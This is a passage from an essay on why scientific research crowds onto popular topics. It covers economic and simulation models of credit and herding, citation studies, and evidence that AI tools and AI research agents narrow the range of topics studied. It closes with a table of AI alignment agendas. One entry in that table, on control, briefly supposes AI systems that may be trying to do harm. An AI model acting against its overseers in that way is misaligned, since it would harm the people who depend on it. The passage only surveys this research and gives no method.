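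A lottery also ignores whatever the reviewers know about the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found indirect evidence that the evaluators closest to a subject were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. A funder that can recruit such evaluators loses more information by drawing lots than one that relies on general panels.

### Later citations and negative results

Novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we might be overlooking important scientific breakthroughs* (2016), *Bias against Novelty in Science* recommends that evaluators wait longer before counting citations, use a wider range of indicators, and include reviewers from other disciplines. Grant renewal panels can also decide before some of a project's papers have appeared. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that 20.8% of the papers that acknowledged an NIH grant appeared more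 than a year after its funding ended, usually too late for the panel to consider.

Counting citations over a longer period costs almost no money, but it does little for postdocs, who have no older papers to be judged on. It also doesn't help researchers who change subject, because the citation penalty for changing (the "pivot penalty") doesn't fade with time, or researchers whose projects produced no paper.

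Credit for negative results would help the last group. In the earlier example from chemistry, a project on a new compound had a 50% chance of publication and earned 6.45 citations on average, while a conventional project had an 80% chance and earned 6.70. If every failed project led to a paper with one citation, the averages would rise to 6.95 and 6.90, making the riskier project the better choice.

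Reviewers would still have to tell sound negative results from badly run experiments. Some journals deal with this by reviewing a study's question and methods before the results exist, and promising to publish the results whatever they are. This protects careful scientists from bad luck, but reviewers, like grant panels, then have no results to overcome their doubts about a surprising idea. That could make it harder for the most unexpected projects to win approval. Writing up and reviewing failures also takes time that scientists could spend on new experiments.

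### Bolder projects on the same topics

Most of these remedies make risk easier to bear without giving anyone a reason to leave a crowded topic. A scientist with seven years of secure funding can work on an unfashionable problem, but can just as easily choose a popular one. If 60 of the 100 eligible proposals in a lottery concern the same method, that method will receive about 60% of the grants. Longer citation windows reduce the advantage of topics that are only briefly popular, but a large topic still has more people to cite each paper. Publishing failures may steer some researchers away from approaches that don't work, but not from a crowded topic where the work is succeeding.

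Current funding practice may even add to crowding. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was less likely to renew grants whose subjects differed most from those of other funded scientists. This gap was the smallest of the four they measured, and some of those subjects may have been unpopular for good reason. Still, scientists seeking renewal would have had slightly better odds if they worked on the same subjects as others.

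A portfolio is the only remedy here that can address crowding directly, because the funder can look at all its grants together and favour topics that have few. It already has a reason to do this, since fifty projects that rely on the same method may all fail for the same reason. Besides counting its own grants, the funder would need to know what other funders support and estimate how much one more researcher would add to each topic.

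## When individual choices put too many people on one problem

Researchers who choose their own topics are more likely to consider how much credit they would get than how much they would contribute. The two can differ, because a newcomer may win credit that somebody else would have won anyway. But competition for credit also makes a crowded topic less attractive, so self-interest can spread researchers out as well as bunch them together.

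### How a prize spreads people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the method that is more likely to work, they all pick X-rays, and if that method fails, the whole community fails.

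Chemists who are competing for a prize can do better. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with an unlimited number of people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Let p be 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and let k be 0.2 for both. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize.

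When all 100 chemists work on X-rays, each has a 0.006 chance of winning. The first to switch to model-building has a 0.054 chance, nine times as high. Others follow until 67 chemists are on X-rays and 33 are on model-building, at which point nobody can improve their odds by switching. The community's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.90, almost exactly what the best possible split would give.

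The prize works here because the first few people on a method add so much to its chance of success. Other methods need a critical mass. For these, Kitcher uses a second formula, in which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If model-building needed 30 people to reach its full 0.3 chance, a single chemist who switched would have about a 0.001 chance of winning the prize, so nobody would leave the X-ray group. Eight chemists who moved together would each have a 0.0066 chance, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once.

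Most discoveries carry no formal prize, but under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the rule is well suited to problems where a second success adds little. Suppose one approach has a 0.8 chance of success and another has an independent 0.5 chance. The second approach makes a difference only if the first fails, so it adds 0.1 to the chance of solving the problem. If every success earned credit, the second team would get credit with probability 0.5. Under the priority rule, that probability is 0.3, assuming that each team is equally likely to finish first when both succeed. This is still more than the 0.1 the team contributes, but closer to it. The rule therefore keeps some people on the less promising approach, though fewer than if every success earned credit.

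A second team's success on the same problem is sometimes valuable. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens gives the example of two cures for the same disease that help partly different patients. The priority rule may then give the second team too little credit. Strevens also considers how a research programme could end up with far more people than it should have, which he calls outcome herding, whatever the cause. Competition for credit reduces this excess, but doesn't eliminate it if scientists are biased towards the programme from the start.

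### Crowds that nobody can see

Kitcher and Strevens assume that researchers know how many people are working on each approach, and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed both assumptions in a computer simulation. They had 500 simulated scientists choose between two projects that were equally valuable and, with enough people, equally likely to succeed. The easier project needed fewer people. Each scientist's expected reward depended on how much they raised their project's chance of success.

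When all the scientists could see each other's choices, most worked on the harder project, because the easier one soon had enough people. Muldoon and Weisberg then scattered the scientists over a surface 35 units across and let each one see only the choices of those within a certain distance. This distance represented how far the scientists communicated, not where they lived. Most chose the easier project when they could see 12 units or less, and all did when they could see less than 7.

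These scientists crowded onto the easier project because each counted only the colleagues they could see and so thought it still needed people, not because they were following others. Disagreement about how easy the projects were had a smaller effect, putting between 1% and 7% of the scientists on the wrong project in the main runs and up to 12% when the difference in difficulty was greater. With 500 scientists, the excess was always on the easier project, but with 50 it was on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse, because it draws more people to whichever approach is more likely to succeed.

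The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of poor information, since real scientists know that they cannot see everyone and could estimate the total from the colleagues they do see. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that these estimates would be biased because scientists mostly know people who work on similar things. But this bias would make a scientist's own topic seem more crowded than it is, which ought to encourage scientists to leave it.

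### Why fair credit can misdirect effort

The researchers in these models all pursue a single goal or choose between equally valuable ones. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, consider projects that differ in importance as well as difficulty. The most natural scheme gives each project credit in proportion to its importance and divides that credit among the researchers who succeed. They show that this scheme generally fails to produce the best allocation of researchers.

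Suppose two researchers each choose between two problems. The easy problem is worth 10, and anyone who tries will solve it. The hard problem is worth 40, but each researcher has only a 10% chance of solving it, so a single attempt is worth 4 on average. The expected total is highest, at 14, when one researcher works on each problem. But if both work on the easy problem, they split its value and get 5 each, and neither would switch to the hard problem for an average of 4. The total is then only 10, because the second solution to the easy problem adds nothing.

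Two apparently unfair ways of giving credit would each fix this. If the field gave 60 units of credit for the hard problem instead of 40, an attempt would earn 6 on average and one researcher would switch. Alternatively, the field could give the more famous researcher 80% of the credit whenever both solve the same problem. The other researcher would then get only 2 from the easy problem, and would do better on the hard one. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for giving extra credit to people who already have plenty. Kleinberg and Oren show that either distortion can lead self-interested researchers to the best allocation. Ackerman and Brânzei (2012) summarise the finding in *The Authorship Dilemma* as a reason fields may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved.

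This does not justify how fields actually give credit, because the extra credit has to go to the right problems, and somebody has to know roughly how hard and how important those problems are. A field that over-rewards the easy problem in the example would give both researchers a stronger reason to stay on it.

### A race with three entrants

Kleinberg and Oren's model leaves out time, but saving time is often the main thing that a second researcher on the same problem can do. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a race to solve an important new problem, in which each scientist decides whether to set aside ordinary work and enter. A participant's average payoff is

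V(h/H) − xd(h/H) − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Reward for solving the problem first | 20 |
| d | Difficulty of the problem | 5 |
| x | Ordinary work given up, per unit of capacity and time | 1 |
| F | Cost of entering, such as learning techniques or buying equipment | 4 |
| h | The participant's capacity, including skill, staff and money | 10, 5 or 4 |
| H | Total capacity of everyone in the race | Depends on who enters |

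The solution could come at any moment. A participant's chance of finding it first is h/H, their share of the total capacity, and the race lasts d/H on average. With the values in the table, a participant's payoff is 15 times their share, minus 4.

In the example, three scholars could try to decode a sequence of symbols from an Australian cave. Alice has a capacity of 10, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4.

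| Who enters | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total payoff | Average time to solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Alice and Bob | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Alice and Carol | 6.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 7 | 0.36 |
| All three | 3.89 | −0.05 | −0.84 | 3 | 0.26 |

If Alice is already in the race, Bob gains by entering, because a third of 15 is more than the entry cost of 4. Carol then stays out, because 4/19 of 15 is only 3.16. Alice and Carol would also be a stable pair, since Bob would lose slightly by joining them. Bergstrom and colleagues think Alice and Bob are the more likely pair, because Bob has more to gain than Carol from taking part and less to lose from entering by mistake. They therefore predict that the scientists with the most capacity will be the ones who take up big new problems.

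Bob gains 1 by entering, but Alice loses 5, so the total payoff falls from 11 to 7. This drop of 4 equals Bob's entry cost. The total amount of ordinary work they give up stays the same, because with 50% more capacity they finish in two-thirds of the time.

The race is crowded only if the time saved is worth less than the extra entry cost. Bob's entry brings the solution forward by a sixth of a unit of time on average. Suppose society receives a steady benefit once the problem is solved, values future benefits as much as present ones, and bears the same costs as the researchers. Bob's entry is worthwhile for society if the benefit is more than 24 per unit of time, since a sixth of 24 is 4, which is his entry cost. Carol's entry would save only another 0.07, so the benefit would have to exceed 57 for hers to be worthwhile. The race has one researcher too many if the benefit is below 24, the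 right number if it is between 24 and 57, and too few if it is above 57. The benefit is probably low for the symbols in the cave and high for the cause of a new epidemic.

These thresholds hold only if Alice and Bob never explore the same dead ends. If half of Bob's effort repeated Alice's, the race would last 0.40 on average instead of 0.33, and together they would give up more ordinary work. Bob's entry would then be worthwhile only if the benefit exceeded 50. The harm from crowding therefore depends on whether the people working on a problem are trying different things.

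A lower entry cost can also make a race more crowded. Bergstrom and colleagues expect entry costs to fall once an approach is clear and its techniques become standard. If the cost fell from 4 to 3, Carol would gain 0.16 by joining Alice and Bob. The three would then receive 6 in total, which is less than Alice and Bob received when the cost was 4.

A problem with several publishable stages can attract too many people to one stage and too few to the next. In another example, Daniela and Elton want to know how a songbird bacterium began to infect poultry. They must first find the mutations responsible, for a reward of 60, and then work out how they act, which has a reward of 30 and costs more to enter. Elton, who has less capacity, joins the first stage but drops out of the second. If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay to the end and, by the paper's formulas, finish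 in 2.31 units of time on average instead of 2.44.

Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that publishing partial results can leave society worse off, but their example seems to show only that it can deter people from the harder stage. With the values they give, the earlier solution is worth only about 1 extra unit to society, while Elton's entry to the second stage alone costs 6.

### Copying people who may know more

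In the race, each additional entrant makes the problem less attractive to everyone else. But if people take others' choices as a sign that a topic is good, each entrant can make it more attractive. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind of herding, in which people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew.

Suppose that researchers choose in turn between topics A and B, one of which is better. Each has private evidence that points to the better topic 70% of the time. The first researcher follows this evidence. If the second researcher's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and we assume that the second researcher also follows their own. The first two choices therefore reveal both researchers' evidence.

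Now suppose that both chose A, and the third researcher's evidence favours B. The third researcher has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B, so the chance that A is better is

(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

The third researcher sensibly chooses A whether or not their own evidence favors it. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade.

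If B is better, there is a 0.09 chance that the evidence misleads both of the first two researchers, and a 0.49 chance that it leads both to B. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that everyone eventually settles on the wrong topic is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If a hundred researchers pooled their evidence instead, they would almost never choose the wrong topic.

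Only the first two choices carried any information, even though a hundred people working on A can look like overwhelming support for it. If two later researchers published their evidence for B, the odds would return to even, so a cascade can end abruptly.

Competition for credit makes cascades less likely. Suppose the better topic carries a fixed reward, split equally among everyone working on it. The third researcher would then expect 0.7/3, or about 0.23, of the reward from joining the two people on A, and 0.3 from working alone on B. They would choose B, and this choice would reveal their evidence to the fourth researcher. Imitation should therefore cause more crowding where newcomers do not have to share the reward, such as on a broad topic where each can publish a separate result.

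### Crowding without mistakes

Researchers can also crowd a topic when they all have the same information and interpret it correctly. In *Maximizing the value of science*, Mandler (2011) assumes that scientists know how every past project turned out, and that a good project makes the next one in its field more promising. Scientists who want to do the most valuable project available then all join the field with the best prospects, even if trying a new field would lead to more valuable research overall.

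Suppose a project in an established field is worth 4. A new field is equally likely to yield projects worth 6 or projects worth nothing, so its first project is worth 3 on average, and each scientist prefers the established field. If ten scientists choose in turn, they all choose the established field and produce 40 in total. But if the first one tries the new field, the other nine can follow if it works and go to the established field if it doesn't. The total is 60 or 36, which averages 48. The first scientist gives up 1 on average, and each of the other nine gains 1 on average.

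Mandler finds that citations sometimes solve this problem, because the later scientists cite the one who opened the field. However, a new field has to succeed before it attracts citations, so scientists who want citations may still avoid it. In other cases they start too many new fields.

Isolation can also help. In the late 1960s, many particle physicists had rejected quantum field theory in favour of a fashionable alternative, the bootstrap model. A group of physicists in the Soviet Union, far from where the bootstrap model was most popular, kept working on a type of field theory that later became part of the standard model.

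This differs from Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, in which scientists crowded together more when they knew less about each other, because the scientists in the two models lack different information. Muldoon and Weisberg hid how many people were working on each project, whereas isolated scientists in Mandler's model do not know which fields have gone well. Ideally, researchers would know how crowded each topic was but judge its promise for themselves. This is difficult in practice because people tend to infer that a crowded topic is promising.

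### Telling four causes apart

Researchers can concentrate on one topic for at least four reasons. They may share good evidence that the topic is promising, or share tools that make them more productive when they work on the same thing. They may be imitating each other. Or the field may reward popularity itself, for instance because a paper on a large topic has more potential readers to cite it.

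Bergstrom and colleagues leave open what would happen in their race if the reward depended on the number of entrants. If the reward were 20 for one entrant, 25 for two and 30 for three, Carol would gain 1.26 by joining Alice and Bob, even though the problem would be no more important. Rewarding popularity can therefore cancel the effect of competition, which would otherwise keep some people away.

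| Cause | Why people join | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared good evidence | The results convince them | People who cannot see each other's choices still pick the topic |
| Shared tools | Other people's software, data or methods make the work easier | People join after somebody releases a tool, and the same researchers then get more done |
| Imitation | They assume that others know something | A crowd attracts people even if it formed by accident |
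| Reward for popularity | The topic brings more citations or better jobs | People join despite private doubts, and move when the rewards change |

Asking researchers to choose a topic before they see what others chose would show how much they agree independently. Chupilkin did this with AI agents, and also gave randomly chosen articles a false head start. Human researchers might follow a false head start either to imitate others or to gain the rewards of working on a popular topic, and the experiment would not show which. Asking them to bet a little money on whether the topic will produce a particular result within five years could help tell these reasons apart. Those who joined because they took the crowd as evidence should be willing to bet on the topic, while those who joined for the rewards might not be. A funder could also guarantee some researchers the same salary and job prospects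 whatever they worked on. If they still chose the popular topic, career rewards would be a less likely explanation.

The effect of tools would be easiest to see when someone releases a good tool for an unpopular topic. If researchers arrive before the topic has a crowd or any striking results, the tool probably attracted them. High output on a popular topic is weaker evidence of this effect, since such topics may attract people who would be productive anywhere.

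It is harder to tell why people leave a topic. They may leave after a disappointing result because they had joined on good evidence and have now changed their minds, or because the result ended a cascade. The size of the disappointment helps to distinguish these cases. One modest negative result should not make researchers abandon a topic that many independent findings support, but it could end a cascade that began with two people's guesses. Researchers who joined for the rewards may stay despite bad news as long as the citations and jobs last.

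Several causes often operate at once. If an impressive result, free software and a wave of newcomers all arrive within a few months, a chart of papers per year cannot separate their effects. Surveys from before the wave would help, as would comparisons with similar topics that had an impressive result but no free software.

Even if we knew the cause, we still wouldn't know whether too many people work on the topic. Good evidence can draw too many people to a topic, as in Mandler's model, and so can a tool that is easy to use, as when Carol joins the race. But imitation can be useful, because a method that needs thirty people before it works may never get them unless some join because others have.

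## Evidence that research attention concentrates

Models can explain how researchers might crowd onto a topic, but testing whether they do requires data on which topics they publish on. Physics has good data because papers in the *Physical Review* journals carry standard subject codes. If crowded topics attract researchers, topics that already have many papers should receive more than their share of new ones.

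### How strongly size attracts new papers

Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, tested this on 315,082 physics papers from 1976 to 2009, treating each of 5,472 codes as a topic. For each year from 1995, they compared the number of new papers on a topic with the number it already had. Small topics far outnumber large ones, so they worked out the rate for a single topic of each size and fitted the formula

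new papers ∝ k^α

Here k is the number of earlier papers on the topic. If the exponent α is 0, a topic's size doesn't affect how many new papers it receives. If α is 1, a topic with ten times as many papers receives ten times as many new ones, and if α is above 1, it receives more than ten times as many.

The exponent α varied from 0.52 to 0.87 between years, so a topic ten times as large received between 3.3 and 7.4 times as many new papers. Large topics attracted more papers, but fewer than in proportion to their size. Suppose α is 0.7, and one topic has 200 papers and another has 20. If the small topic gains 4 papers in a year, the large one gains about 20, so the small topic grows by 20% and the large one by only 10%. At that rate the small topic slowly catches up in relative size, whereas under runaway crowding it would fall further behind.

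Wei and colleagues conclude that physicists follow hot topics, though less strongly than people follow popularity in many other settings. But the exponent α could be positive even if no physicist followed hot topics. If physicists never changed topic and each wrote one paper a year, a topic with ten times as many physicists would receive ten times as many papers, and α would be about 1. Distinguishing between physicists following hot topics and staying on their own would take data on individual researchers' moves between topics.

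The measure is also poor at detecting fashions, because a topic's size includes every paper since 1976. A topic that was popular in the 1980s and has since been abandoned still counts as large, and one that began two years ago and doubles every year counts as small. A rush to a new topic would therefore lower the exponent.

### Mathematicians, economists and biomedical scientists

A follow-up, *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), applied the method to three more disciplines and separated the most prestigious journals from the rest. The last column of the table shows how many times as many new papers a topic receives in the less prestigious journals when it is ten times as large as another topic.

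| Discipline | α, top journals | α, other journals | Effect of tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 5.4 |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.8 |

Li and colleagues were surprised to find that mathematicians were the most attracted to large topics, because mathematicians often say that they follow their own interests.

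The ranking of disciplines is less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues fitted the formula only to topics with 10 to 300 papers, or up to 3,000 in biomedicine, because larger topics were too rare to give a smooth curve. Yet their totals imply averages above those limits, with about 500 papers per economics code and 18,000 per biomedical code. In those two disciplines, the exponents are therefore weak evidence about the largest topics, where crowding would matter most. The exponents also changed when they used broader or narrower biomedical codes.

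The comparison between journals is more reliable because it uses the same codes for both groups of journals. In all four disciplines, papers in top journals were less concentrated on large topics. Li and colleagues also found that highly cited papers in mathematics were more likely to be on large topics, but they found no clear pattern in the other disciplines. This only weakly supports the idea that researchers gather on large topics to collect citations. It is consistent with the finding that papers on growing machine learning topics ranked higher in citations, because a topic can be large without growing.

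Incentives may explain some of the differences between countries. In the physics data for 2008, the exponent was 0.74 for the United States, 0.83 for Europe, 0.93 for Japan and 1.06 for China. Li and colleagues speculate that Chinese researchers favour large topics partly because they received bonuses based on how many papers they published in indexed journals. They also suggest that a young scientific system may need time to catch up, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

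### A large topic may deserve its size

Li and colleagues point out that the largest topics may be the most valuable, and that nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's value. Subject codes also differ in breadth. One physics code covers quantum mechanics, so two papers that share it may be almost unrelated.

Even if we could measure a topic's importance perfectly, its fair share of papers would not be proportional to that importance. Suppose n papers on a topic are worth V√n in total, where V measures the topic's importance, so each further paper adds less than the one before. Effort is best divided when an extra paper would add the same amount to every topic, which happens when the number of papers is proportional to V². A topic twice as important as another should then have four times as many papers, and it is crowded only if it has more. If extra papers lost their value faster,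 the more important topic's fair share would be smaller.

To show that a topic is crowded, one therefore has to compare what another paper would add there with what it would add elsewhere. A simulation can attempt this comparison, but one cannot make it by counting papers.

### Choosing experiments that map a field faster

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) models biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules and research as a series of experiments that gradually reveal its links. It uses millions of articles over 30 years, along with patents, to estimate how scientists choose which two molecules to study together. The choice depended on how central each molecule already was and how far apart the two were in the network. Scientists mostly worked on and around central, well-known molecules, and became more conservative as a field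 matured.

The study mentioned earlier used a supercomputer to simulate thousands of alternatives to scientists' actual strategy. By that comparison, scientists' caution slowed discovery, especially in mature fields, where taking more risks and repeating less work would have uncovered the network faster.

Testing a field's central molecules yields fewer discoveries as the field matures. Suppose these molecules have 100 links, 80 of them undiscovered. A scientist who tests one of the linked pairs at random has an 80% chance of finding something new. Once only five links remain undiscovered, the chance is 5%, and most tests repeat what others have done. Testing two distant molecules with a 10% chance of success is then more likely to produce a discovery.

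This comparison is between scientists' real, conservative choices and faster alternatives from a simulation. Efficiency in the simulation is the number of experiments needed to uncover links, not the number of treatments found. By this standard, a repeated experiment is wasted effort, even though repetition is also how scientists discover that an earlier result was wrong.

Outside researchers raised related doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, was impressed by the analysis but asked whether scientists chose conservative experiments because of incentives or for good scientific reasons. The statistician John Ioannidis added that synthesis and step-by-step progress can sometimes be worth more than disruptive innovation. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told Inside Science that the team planned to pick promising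 combinations that scientists were unlikely to try and have robots test them as possible cancer treatments. Finding treatments this way would be much better evidence than any simulation that conservative research misses discoveries.

### Large fields and their fixed canon

Attention can also concentrate on particular papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They found that citations become more concentrated when a subject publishes more papers each year.

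| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the least cited half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most cited papers are also harder to displace in subjects that publish more papers. Chu and Evans found that the correlation between one year's ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers and the next year's rose from 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those with 100,000, where 1 means the order stayed the same. In the largest subjects, the top papers kept their citations from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% annually.

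Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers who cannot keep up with all the new papers may judge them by their relation to famous papers, which encourages authors to cite those famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit with them. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and none has time to spread across the field.

According to an estimate from papers published in 1980, a paper that eventually joined the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a subject with 100,000. Faster recognition might appeal to a researcher on a short contract who is choosing a field. However, papers in large subjects were less likely to ever reach the top 0.1%, and those that didn't get there quickly were unlikely to be recognized later.

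Field size may not be the cause of concentrated attention. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe another possibility, in which a small new field tries various directions until it settles on a productive canon, which then helps the field grow. Size still made a difference after they adjusted for the passage of time, but they say they cannot rule out other causes.

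A field can also progress rapidly while its most cited papers stay the same. The same article has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982. It describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein, and biologists cite it because they use the method, whatever they are studying. Chu and Evans mention this example themselves and concede that nobody would call the field stagnant.

There is further evidence that papers in large fields rarely break new ground. The share of disruptive papers, which later work tends to cite without citing their sources, fell from 49% in subjects with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in those with 100,000. But if authors in large fields have longer reference lists, they will more often cite a paper's sources along with the paper, and this share will fall even if the work is just as original.

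The study shows that citations concentrate within large fields, but not that researchers in those fields crowd onto the same problems. Its subject areas are very broad, so the list of famous papers in one could stay stable while hundreds of small topics within it come and go.

### Scientists who use AI

AI could make concentration worse if it works better on some topics than on others. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model classified 310,957 of these papers, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications matched those of human experts fairly well.

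Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, but AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

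One study measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. It drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, found the centre of each set, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The distance was also shorter for AI papers in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

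Hao and colleagues describe the narrower range of topics in papers that use AI as a contraction of science's focus, but their comparison does not establish a contraction. They compared papers that use AI with papers that do not, rather than science before and after AI. Papers that share any family of methods, such as microscopy, would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than a random selection. AI would shrink a field's range only if it drew scientists away from more distant topics, and the comparison does not show what they would otherwise have studied. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

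Hao and colleagues also found that two papers citing the same AI paper are 22% less likely to be linked by a citation than two papers citing the same ordinary paper. They take this as a sign that AI papers attract "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same problem without building on each other's work. The pattern might reflect duplicated effort, but it might also arise because people in unrelated areas borrow the same tool. The second explanation fits the finding that papers citing a typical AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing an ordinary one.

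How much scientists used AI in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a good deal. Scientists may therefore be crowding into topics because AI works there, rather than because they imitate each other or are rewarded for choosing popular topics. This could still leave important questions neglected if they have little data.

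Most of these papers used older methods, such as image-recognition networks, and the evidence on language models is preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* reviews this and other work and calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge but hinder search farther from it.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also cites research showing that AI greatly improves work on some tasks and leaves others as hard as before. This difference would give scientists a reason to favour projects made up of the tasks AI helps with.

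### Ideas from AI agents

AI agents can now propose research topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with real papers from the same areas. The ideas came from five agent systems and five language models, and covered 155 areas across 12 fields. Each agent received five related papers and was told to propose something new. For every measure except the first, the real papers were later ones that cited at least one of those five.

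| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first row is the most direct evidence of concentration. AI ideas were 7.5% closer together than human papers, and the pattern held in every field except mathematics. Using a variety of models did not reduce the concentration much, because ideas from different models were also closer together than human papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

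The second row is less convincing, because a paper on another topic may cite one of the five starting papers in passing. Human researchers would then look adventurous by this measure even if they were not. A fairer test would give them the same five papers and the same instruction.

The third row is arguably evidence against crowding. The keywords are the most common ones in the following year's papers, so agents that cover fewer of them match the direction of human research less closely. The agents cluster, but not especially on topics that are about to become popular.

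An idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang used the average for the 20 most similar human papers as its citation score. This average only weakly predicts a real paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.155. The overall score of 0.387 is also oddly low, since each of the five agent systems scored between 0.411 and 0.427. The individual scores would put the gap at 13% to 16%, not the reported 21%.

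Four of the five models were fairly small, and more capable ones have appeared since. The strongest, GPT-5.4, matched human papers on the citation score, but its ideas were more similar to one another than those of any other model, so more capable models might not produce more varied ideas. These ideas are also only proposals, and a scientist using an agent can ask for fifty and pursue the strangest.

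### When agents see what others chose

The agents in that study did not see each other's ideas. In Chupilkin's experiment, described earlier, some groups of agents could see how often others had picked each article. Together, those groups picked 73 of the 114 articles at least once, while the groups without counts picked 90. Agents who saw the counts also picked fewer articles each, an average of 14.3 compared with 17.3 for those who didn't.

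Agents favoured mostly the same articles with or without counts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.953, so the counts mainly led agents to choose articles they already tended to like. But chance also had lasting effects. If an article was ten percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents in a group with counts, it was about three points more popular than expected among the next ninety. In groups without counts, such an early lead almost vanished.

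The false head starts had an even larger effect, which did not fade over the next ten agents. Chupilkin gave these head starts only to articles of middling popularity, where they are most likely to matter, so the effect would probably be smaller for articles that nearly every agent would choose or ignore anyway.

These agents had no careers and gained nothing by choosing a popular article, so the rewards that might lead human researchers to follow a crowd cannot explain the agents' choices. They may have treated the counts as evidence of quality, or as a hint about what the task required. They were also only choosing what to read, which is a much smaller commitment than choosing a topic to study for a year.

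Rewards could start to influence AI agents once they write papers for publication. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how safe papers that take little effort could overload reviewers, whose hastier judgements would then favour more such papers. The model's numbers are illustrative, and whether AI research will go this way depends partly on choices its designers have yet to make. In Chupilkin's experiment, hiding the citation counts was enough to make the agents read more broadly.

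## How alignment researchers come to choose their topics

Alignment research is still small enough that people have tried to list all of its agendas and estimate how many researchers work on each. The most detailed attempt is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers about 70 agendas and about 800 papers, posts and other links from the year to November 2025. The table shows a selection. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

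| Agenda | What it involves | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Working out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking current models to find failures | 100+ | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Testing what models can do | 100+ | 34 |
| Sparse coding | Breaking a model's internal activity into many simpler parts, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
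| Control | Getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to do harm | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how different minds could come to share concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network that predict its rare behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 | 6 |

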